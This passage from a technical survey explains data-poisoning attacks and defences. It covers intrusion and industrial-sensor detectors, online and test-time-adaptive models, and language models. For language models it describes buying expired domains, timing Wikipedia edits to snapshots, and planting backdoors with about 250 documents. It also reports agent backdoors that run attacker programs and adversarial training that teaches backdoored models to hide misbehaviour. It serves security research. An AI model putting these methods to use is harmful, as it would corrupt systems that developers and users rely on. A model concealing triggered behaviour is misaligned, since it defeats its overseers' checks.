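The attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii with 5% of the data, by 0.25 radii with 20%, and by one radius with 50%.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all the honest points, but moving the sphere may leave some of them outside, where they raise false alarms and no longer help hold the centre in place. Kloft and Laskov showed that a limit on false alarms also restricts the attacker. An operator can enforce such a limit by stopping the detector from updating when false alarms become too common. Kloft and Laskov's experiments with real web traffic and real attacks closely matched the calculated limits.

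### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

A small share of poisoned data can do more harm when a detector gives extra weight to extreme values. One such detector monitors a large network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

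PCA measures variation by squared distance from the average, so a point twice as far out counts four times as much. An attacker who controls one node of the network can add bursts of extra traffic along the route they plan to flood later. At the next retraining, PCA may treat large variation along that route as normal, and the flood then looks less unusual.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes. The data covered 54 links, each measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The detector used four principal components. In the one-off attack, the attacker added traffic throughout one week and launched the flood the next.

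With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Increasing the average traffic on the poisoned route by 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%.

The gradual attack spread the poisoning over several retrainings. A 5% weekly increase gave the attacker a 50% chance of avoiding detection after three weeks, twice the rate of the one-off attack with 10% more traffic. But if total traffic on the route grew by 5% a week, it would be about 16% higher after three weeks, so some of the improvement could come from adding more traffic overall.

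Nelson compared attacks in which the amount of poison grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week, doubling in about 70, 35, 14 or 5 weeks. The two faster attacks greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks, while the two slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

Before retraining, the detector discarded data that had raised an alarm, but this gave little protection. It caught a substantial amount of poison only in the first weeks of the fastest attack. After that, the poison it had already accepted made later poison look normal.

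Using more than four main directions didn't help either. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) instead replaced PCA with a version less sensitive to extreme values and changed how the detector sets its alarm threshold. In Nelson's tests, the new detector performed about as well as the old one on clean data and lost only a little accuracy when the attacker added 10% more traffic.

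It also responded differently to gradual poisoning. Missed floods peaked a few weeks into the two faster attacks and then became less common, because the detector rejected more and more of the poison. Under the two slower attacks, they kept increasing gradually but seemed to level off. So a robust learning method can stop gradual poisoning from building on itself, although a patient attacker can still get some more floods past the detector.

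### Industrial sensors that raise no alarm

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, found similar weaknesses in neural networks that monitor pumps, valves and tanks. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The detector raises an alarm only if the error stays above a threshold throughout a series of readings.

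The operator retrains the detector regularly, using only data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and knows how the detector works. They want the detector to accept false readings that would, for example, make a control system overfill a tank. Keeping the schedule secret gives limited protection, because the attacker can keep sending the poisoned readings until a retraining includes them.

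Kravchik and colleagues used data from a small water treatment plant that a university in Singapore built for security research. They simulated seven attacks on the water-level sensors. The poisoned readings moved step by step from normal values towards the false ones, and the researchers retrained the detector after each step. The table shows results for the simpler of their two methods.

| Readings the detector considers together | Attacks that succeeded | Poisoned samples needed |
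|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 |

Discarding data that raised an alarm therefore slowed the attacks but did not stop most of them. The delay could still be useful. If the operator retrained once a week and each retraining let the attacker add one more sample, an attack that needed 39 samples would take nine months. By then, the plant's normal behaviour might have changed enough to make the poison ineffective, or an employee might have noticed the odd readings.

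Kravchik and colleagues tested three ways to slow the attacker further:

- **Lowering the alarm threshold.** Two of the attacks changed the readings so gradually that one or two poisoned samples were enough at the usual threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, one of the two failed unless the detector considered only two readings at a time. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 on this dataset without causing false alarms.
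- **Considering more readings together.** This usually forced the attacker to use more samples. It lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 0.846 to between 0.82 and 0.83.
- **Running two detectors.** On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 samples to poison a detector that considered 2 readings and 5 to poison one that considered 22. When either detector could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62.

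Combining two detectors is promising because the combination was much harder to poison than either detector alone. But the experiment used artificial signals and a single attack method.

The network's last layer also limited its output to values between −1 and 1, while normal readings ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 after scaling. The detector therefore couldn't learn to reconstruct readings below −1 or above 1, however long the attack continued. An operator could add similar fixed limits based on physical facts, such as the height of a tank, and exclude them from retraining.

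### Why operators retrain anyway

An operator could close this route by never retraining, but the detector would gradually become less accurate. Kravchik and colleagues cite work by Zizzo and colleagues on two datasets collected at different times from the same industrial test site. Normal behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until it was retrained.

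Ordinary changes at the site were enough to cause this. Spam filters and malware detectors also face people who change their methods to evade detection, so these systems may lose accuracy faster. Once a spammer finds wording that gets past a filter, that wording will keep working until somebody updates the filter.

Decay is also the more certain risk, because it affects every detector whose environment changes, while poisoning requires someone with the skill, access and motivation to attack that system. In the experiments on network traffic, the one-off attack raised missed floods from 4% to 24%, which is serious, but the detector still caught most of them. For most operators, retraining with some precautions is probably safer than not retraining. But if normal behaviour changes slowly, frequent updates bring little benefit and give attackers more chances.

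### Checks before a new model goes live

**A trusted test set** can catch poison that lowers accuracy on ordinary data, but it may miss a more selective attack. Kravchik and colleagues required their simulated attacker to cause no false alarms on normal data, so a successfully poisoned detector would have passed a test that used only normal data.

The test set should therefore also contain recorded attacks. If last month's detector recognised a false water level and this month's doesn't, the operator has good reason to reject the new model. This test works only for attacks similar to those in the test set.

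The operator also has to choose what to compare the new model with. In the upload limit example, a rule that allows each update to change the limit by up to 10% would approve all eight updates. Comparing the latest limit with the one from eight weeks earlier would show that it had more than doubled. Legitimate growth can cause a similar increase, so a person would have to find out the reason.

Limits on how much training data each contributor can supply have the clearest theoretical support. If nobody can supply more than 5%, the formula for the simple detector implies that an attacker can move its centre by only about 0.05 radii. But the limit has to apply to whatever influences the model. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker supplied few of the messages but most of the words. An attacker with many accounts can also get around a per-account limit.

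Laishram and Phoha **filter the data** between the buffer and the retraining step. Their filter, Curie, groups examples with similar features and discards those whose labels don't match the rest of their group. This suits attacks with false labels, but the dictionary emails really are spam, so there would be no mismatch between label and content to detect. None of the experiments on spam, network traffic or industrial sensors tested adversarial training as a defence.

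Holding data back before training on it gives staff time to find problems and slows gradual attacks. Suppose a company retrains every week but waits four weeks before using new data. The attacker then has to wait about five weeks for each increase in the limit, so eight increases take about 40 weeks instead of eight. However, the detector is always four weeks behind. That may be acceptable for a water plant, but a spam filter could miss most of a short campaign.

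**Rollback** means returning to an earlier model when the new one turns out to be bad. It is quick if the company has kept its old models, but the company still has to remove the poisoned data before the next retraining. It also has to know which model was the last good one. A sudden drop in accuracy may show when a one-off attack happened, but a gradual attack may have no obvious starting point, and last month's model could already have been trained on most of the poisoned data.

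## Models updated continuously from a data stream

A company can't hold data back for four weeks if its model has to learn from each example as it arrives. Some recommendation systems update on users' feedback as it comes in, and a chatbot could do the same with its users' replies. The retraining interval then shrinks to seconds, which is too short for anyone to inspect the data or test the new model.

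These systems update incrementally, so the order of the data matters. When a developer trains from scratch on a stored dataset, the algorithm usually shuffles the data, and an attacker can't choose when the model trains on the poison. With a stream, the attacker may be able to time the poison and watch how the model responds before sending the next example.

### Choosing where to put the poison

Suppose a model consists of a single number, and each update moves it a fraction η of the way towards the newest example. After 400 examples with η fixed at 0.01, the last example accounts for 1% of the model's value and the first for only 0.02%. But many algorithms take smaller and smaller steps. If η is 0.25 for the first example, 0.25/2 for the second and 0.25/400 for the last, the first accounts for 6% of the final value and the last for 0.06%. An attacker who can alter only a few examples should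 pick late ones if η is fixed and early ones if it shrinks this way.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this choice for classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two classes. Their semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream and then releases the result. Their fully online attacker wants every model along the way to do badly, as when a financial tool predicts prices while it learns. If f(wₜ) is the error rate after t updates, and there are T updates in all, the two attackers solve:

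> semi-online: max f(w_T)
>
> fully online: max [ f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T) ]

Wang and Chaudhuri tested their attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including spam and handwritten 1s and 7s. Without an attack, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. They compared their attacks with one that computed strong poison but put it at random places in the stream, and with one that only flipped labels. The best attacks that took account of the order of the stream did more damage than either, except on an artificial dataset with two features. Wang and Chaudhuri report the results in graphs and give no overall figure for the extra damage.

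The attacks altered data at roughly the points the single-number example suggests. Semi-online attacks mostly altered examples near the end of the stream when the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and near the start when it shrank fast. Fully online attacks tended to begin early, since a model damaged early gives wrong answers for longer.

Models with fast-shrinking steps were especially vulnerable, probably because they depend heavily on the first few examples. As a defence, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of all the models from the second half of the stream instead of the latest model, though they did not test this. In the single-number example with η at 0.01, averaging would lower the largest share any one example can have from 1% to 0.43%.

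### Attacking without knowing what comes next

The attacker in those experiments knows the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped this assumption. Their attacker knows how the model learns and can see its current state and all past data, but not future data. Each time an example arrives, the attacker may alter it before the model trains on it.

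They treat the attack as a control problem, like keeping a vehicle on course. At every step the attacker pays a cost:

> cost = λ × (distance between the model and the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the example)

The weight λ sets how much the goal matters compared with the effort. The attacker tries to keep the total cost low over time, so a large change now can be worthwhile if it reduces later costs by more than it adds.

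The attacker guesses future examples from past ones, works out the best changes for, say, the next 100 steps, and makes only the first change. When the next example arrives, the attacker plans again. In another version, a neural network learns in advance which changes to make.

Zhang and colleagues first attacked a program that estimates the centres of two clusters of numbers. The program's estimates started at −2 and +2. The true centres were −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted −3 and +3, so the honest data pulled the estimates away from the attacker's targets. The table shows the total cost after 500 examples.

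| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead | 1,265 |
| Uses a network trained in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

Attackers who did not know the future data did less than 1% worse than those who did. Attackers who did not plan ahead did much worse, because their small changes at each step never moved the estimates close to the goal. The attackers who planned made large changes at first to move the model, then small ones to hold it in place. They behaved similarly on ten real datasets. A filter that looks for unusual data would therefore have its best chance early in the attack.

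The experiments favoured the attacker by letting it alter every example and by using honest data that never drifted. In the tests on real data, Zhang and colleagues also allowed up to 24 hours to plan 300 steps, or almost five minutes per example, which is too slow for a fast stream. The network trained in advance avoids most of that delay.

### A quiet phase before the damage

An attacker who plans ahead can also hide the attack from an operator who monitors accuracy and stops the updates when it falls. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that keeps accuracy almost steady for many updates and then ruins it in a single update.

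The attack relies on the same approximation as gradient matching. If g_test is the gradient of the loss on ordinary test data, g_batch is the gradient on the next training batch and β is the step size, one update gives:

> new loss ≈ old loss − β × (g_test · g_batch)

Normally the product is positive, so the update lowers the loss. In the quiet phase, the attacker sends batches that make this product strongly negative but hardly change the old loss. If the old loss is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the next update lowers the loss to 0.3 when the product is 2, but raises it to 2.5 when the product is −20.

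Until that update, both models can have the same accuracy. Monitoring accuracy after each update misses the earlier poisoning because accuracy measures the model's current answers, while the attacker is changing how the model will react to a later batch. The final batch doesn't have to contain poison. Unlike in a backdoor attack, the attacker never needs to alter an input after training.

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 updates, reaching 83.38% accuracy. They then altered the images in later batches, and ended this quiet phase of the attack early if accuracy fell below about 80%.

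| Final batch | Change without a quiet phase | Accuracy after the quiet phase | Accuracy after the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | +0.69 points | 80.90% | 76.94% |
| Altered by up to 8/255 | −1.27 points | 81.31% | 76.05% |
| Altered by up to 16/255 | −2.53 points | 80.02% | 71.10% |
| Altered by up to about 25/255 | −2.86 points | 81.16% | 70.13% |

The quiet phase lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points, which an operator might dismiss as normal variation. One more batch then lowered it by up to 11 points. Pang and colleagues got a 12-point drop by also changing a setting of the training algorithm, which an attacker who controls only the data couldn't do.

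The damage was much worse in a simulation of federated learning, where the attacker could alter the parameter updates directly. After 1,000 quiet updates the model was still 82.09% accurate, but a single update on a clean batch then reduced this to 27.66%. Without the quiet phase, one poisoned update lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. The fall to 27.66% shows how well the method can work, but it isn't a fair estimate of how much damage an attacker could do by altering images.

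Pang and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. The 27.66% result already used a loose limit of 10. Accuracy was 69.54% with a limit of 1 and 80.98% with a limit of 0.1, but tight limits also slow learning from clean data. Four anomaly detectors rated images from the quiet phase as more normal than ordinary poisoned images, so the detectors were less useful against them.

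An operator could apply each update to a copy of the model and release it only if accuracy does not drop. This would catch the final batch, but the live model would still be sensitive to it. Rolling back the model would also be difficult, because the accuracy records might not show when the quiet phase began.

### Models that adapt to the inputs they classify

Some models learn from the unlabelled inputs they are classifying. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps when conditions change suddenly, such as when fog appears in front of a camera. It also lets anyone who can submit an input influence the model.

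Many of these methods rely on batch normalisation, a step inside the network that subtracts an average from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. An ordinary model uses averages saved from training, while an adapting model recomputes them from the current batch. Suppose 10 images in a batch of 200 come from an attacker. If a feature averages 0 over the honest images and has a value of 20 in each of the attacker's, its average over the whole batch is 1. An honest image with a value of 0.5 then has a value of −0.5 after the subtraction, instead of about 0.5, even though the image itself hasn't changed.

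Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this effect to change a model's predictions on other people's inputs. They tested six adaptation methods on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar flaws. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to a targeted image, which the attacker had not altered, in at least 92.8% of trials. On similarly degraded CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%. With the simplest adaptation method, 20 malicious images also raised the error rate on the honest ImageNet photographs from 48% to 79%.

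Starting from an adversarially trained model cut the attack success rate by about 80% when there were 8 malicious images, but with 32 the attack still worked more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also mixed the averages from training with those from the current batch. With 60% of the weight on the training averages, the average in the example above would rise only to 0.4, and the honest image's value would stay positive. Together, the two measures reduced the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images to about 20%, though an attack with more images could still succeed.

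*MedBN* (2024) instead replaces the batch average with an estimate that extreme inputs affect less. (The median of the 200 values in the example would stay near 0.)

### Attackers with less information

Wu and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker could read the current model and everybody else's inputs, which few outsiders could do. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that assuming this level of access exaggerates the danger. Their attacker knows only the model's starting parameters, can't see other users' inputs, and has to send poison while the system is running. The attacker uses the answers to their own queries to train a copy that imitates the changing model.

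The table shows error rates on honest users' degraded CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the worst result from seven attacks, including two that Su and colleagues designed.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues, with less information | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 26.04% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 45.20% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 18.34% |
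| ROID | 16.37% | 17.77% | 19.12% |

TENT trains on every input to make the model more confident, so it also learns from poisoned inputs. CoTTA and ROID use a slowly changing average of past models, and the attacks hardly affected them except on ImageNet. There, the worst attacks raised their error rates by about 6 points when the poison was evenly spread and by about 10 when it came in bursts.

Su and colleagues then added defences one at a time to a simple method like TENT. The method alone had error rates of 54.07% and 73.86% under their two attacks. Ignoring inputs the model was unsure about lowered these to 46.24% and 35.86%. Requiring consistent answers for slightly varied copies of each input lowered them to 24.01% and 20.05%, and a moving average brought both to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack. Resetting randomly chosen parameters to their original values helped alone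 but added nothing to the other three defences.

Each update shifts the moving average only 0.1% of the way towards the fast-changing model. If an attacker kept the fast-changing model at a bad setting, the average would move about 10% of the way there after 100 updates and 63% after 1,000. The average therefore protects well against a short burst of poison but less well against a long campaign.

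A low overall error rate is also weak evidence against selective attacks. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave their attacker similarly limited information but a narrower aim: to change the answers only for inputs that carry a trigger. They report that the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, while the mix of answers to other inputs stayed close to normal. The attack resembles a backdoor, but the attacker doesn't alter the original training data. The operator has no correct labels for the incoming data, so they can't measure accuracy directly.

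These defences still need harder tests. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence but leaves attacks that take full account of the changing model to a separate study, because such attacks are difficult to carry out properly.

### What slower updates would change

If a company collected a day's data and shuffled it before training, an attacker could no longer choose which example comes last or react after each update. The attacker would also find it harder to arrange a quiet phase followed by a final batch. The closest evidence is Wang and Chaudhuri's comparison, in which poison at random positions did less damage. However, an attacker could still shift the model a little each day, as with the intrusion detectors that retrain on a schedule.

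With test-time adaptation, the operator could adapt the model on earlier inputs and then freeze it while it answers, so that one user's input couldn't affect the result for another's in the same batch. Adapting to each input separately also avoids this problem, but Wu and colleagues note that methods that do this usually perform worse. A frozen model also can't adapt to a sudden change, such as fog in front of a camera, until its next update. Without any adaptation, the CIFAR-10 model that Su and colleagues tested misclassified 43.81% of the degraded images, more than twice as many as with CoTTA or ROID under the worst attack.

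## Language models retrained on web pages and user feedback

Developers retrain language models far less often than streaming systems update, but on much more data, most of it written by strangers. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of example answers and ratings to turn it into a useful assistant. An attacker can try to poison pretraining by changing web pages, and post-training by rating the model's answers.

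### Web pages that change before the download

Some of the largest image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright stop the maintainers from publishing the images, so each developer has to download them, sometimes years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides which image the developer gets. By then, some of the addresses have lapsed and anyone can buy them.

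Researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. When they replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the chosen pictures as intended 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues also bought a few expired web addresses, put no poisoned data on them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the collections for signs of a real attack and found none.

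In this case, old data are safer than fresh data. A developer who kept a copy from when the list came out mostly has the images that the maintainer saw, but downloading everything again for each retraining gives the new owners of lapsed addresses another chance to substitute their own images. Even a new list carries some risk, because compiling it takes time. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it appeared, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the addresses of 0.1% of its images.

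### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia is a common source of training text. It doesn't let developers crawl the live site, but publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot.

An attacker who can predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied into a snapshot needs a malicious edit to survive only until then. The snapshot keeps the edit permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

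They worked this out from the public edit history and made no edits themselves. In practice, Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep an attacker well below these figures.

Each snapshot gives the attacker another chance to insert poison, but it also leaves out earlier malicious edits that editors have since undone. Developers remove that poison if they replace the old snapshot with the new one, but keep it if they add the new snapshot to the old one.

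### Which remedies were adopted

A maintainer can protect a list of images by publishing a cryptographic hash for each one, a short code computed from the image file. Altering the file changes the code, so a developer can recompute it after downloading and discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the collections, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download tool.

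The hash check rejects any image whose file has changed, and most of the images it rejects are probably harmless. One collection listed 3.3 million images in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the original files, since websites often resize or compress their pictures. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

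Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90% of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. They also proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

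Neither remedy works for the web as a whole, which has no trusted original to compare each page with and nobody reviewing every change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, and that quality filters do little to stop it. Whether that is a serious risk depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs.

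### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

The researchers trained models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

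The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of getting through, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

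Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They fitted this formula to the results:

> success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller, which quickly pushes the success rate towards 100%. The formula implies that when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. (Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well.)

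This weakens the case for diluting a backdoor with fresh data, and it agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem about classifiers.

Dilution still helps against availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. The damage was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depended on the model and how long it had trained. Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if a were 1, and cut it to a quarter if a were 2.

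### Training on clean data afterwards

Training a model on clean data after it has been poisoned is different from adding clean data to the poisoned training set. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They then continued pretraining it on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. In one test, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase in training would lower the rate by about the same amount.

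The early part of this clean training could even help the attacker. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. Clean training soon corrected these mistakes, but the real trigger kept working.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 examples. An operator who updates an existing model with clean data may therefore remove a backdoor that would survive retraining from scratch on all the data. Retraining from scratch usually has the advantage, and updating removes the backdoor only if the new data are clean and there are enough of them.

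### Replications and limits

Other fine-tuning experiments have reproduced the main result. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. Whether the model learned a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The amount of clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, a backdoor was more likely to activate without the trigger and so reveal its presence.

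Larger models may need even less poison. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, while one with 1.5 billion needed 23.

But 250 documents may not be enough for every purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues planted a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than today's largest. Their result makes a more complicated attack on a leading model more plausible, but it doesn't prove that such an attack would work.

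Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent tried to download and run the program at least once in 32 attempts.

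| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked best when the poison was ordinary prose, which is hard to filter out. Because clean data can't be guaranteed, they recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which could stop the attack even if nobody finds the trigger.

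Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. With the rare string and the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the last two probably differ by chance. The backdoor hardly worked with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered.

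### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In some cases, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German.

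They then repeated the training with 100,000 more lists, which the model had produced for other users without the instruction about German. After this training, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by the contrast between poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the request for numbers, so either could be the cue for German. The training method tends to link German to the request instead of the name. Clean lists without the name show that the request alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

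The researchers also found this effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled digits from other classes. When they put the patch on new digits from those other classes, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

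The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor didn't form at all if there were too few poisoned examples. A developer who adds a broad mixture of new web pages may therefore face less of this risk than one who collects more data for the same narrow task. Testing a suspicious batch by training on it alone can also miss the poison, because the batch may have no effect until it is mixed with clean data.

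### One user's ratings

Many companies ask users to rate a chatbot's answers, and some later train on those ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change the model for everyone this way. That should be difficult, because a user can't write the answers that the model trains on, and thousands of honest ratings should outweigh a few hostile ones.

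Their simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a good rating whenever it produces the false one. The next round of training makes the model more likely to produce the false statement, even when other users ask about the subject normally.

In most experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the attacker tried to teach the model that an invented animal was real. The model chose the false statement on 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's general ability hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

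Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Limiting each user to 5% of the data would be far too generous, since it would allow about 500 hostile ratings in a set of that size. A fixed limit on each user's number of ratings would work better against this attack, although an attacker could open more accounts.

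The attack was much weaker when the questions had no answer options, which is how most people use a chatbot. For the invented animal and the false news, the model usually kept its original answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings in a preliminary test were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But the attacker got the model to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact.

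The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the tests used a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. Another common method, DPO, compares pairs of answers, and with it the effect was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but judging by these figures, DPO appears to have been a good deal more resistant.

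Hillel and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on small open models, using data that imitated one user's activity. They didn't attack a commercial chatbot, and they note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. They also don't describe any real case of someone poisoning a chatbot this way. The closest incident they mention is OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. They cite it as a risk of learning from user feedback, not as the work of an attacker.

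### Adversarial training after a backdoor is in place

For a language model, adversarial training usually means searching for prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to respond properly to them. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that this training sometimes taught models with a backdoor to recognise the trigger more precisely and hide the bad behaviour, instead of removing that behaviour.

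The contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe may help explain this. If the search never finds the real trigger, all the new training examples show good behaviour on inputs that lack it. Training on them teaches the model not to misbehave in response to anything else, but does not change its response to the trigger. By contrast, Niu and colleagues repaired image classifiers with adversarial examples that affected the network much as the trigger did.

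Later experiments have mostly tested ordinary training on good answers. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but must know what the backdoor makes the model do.

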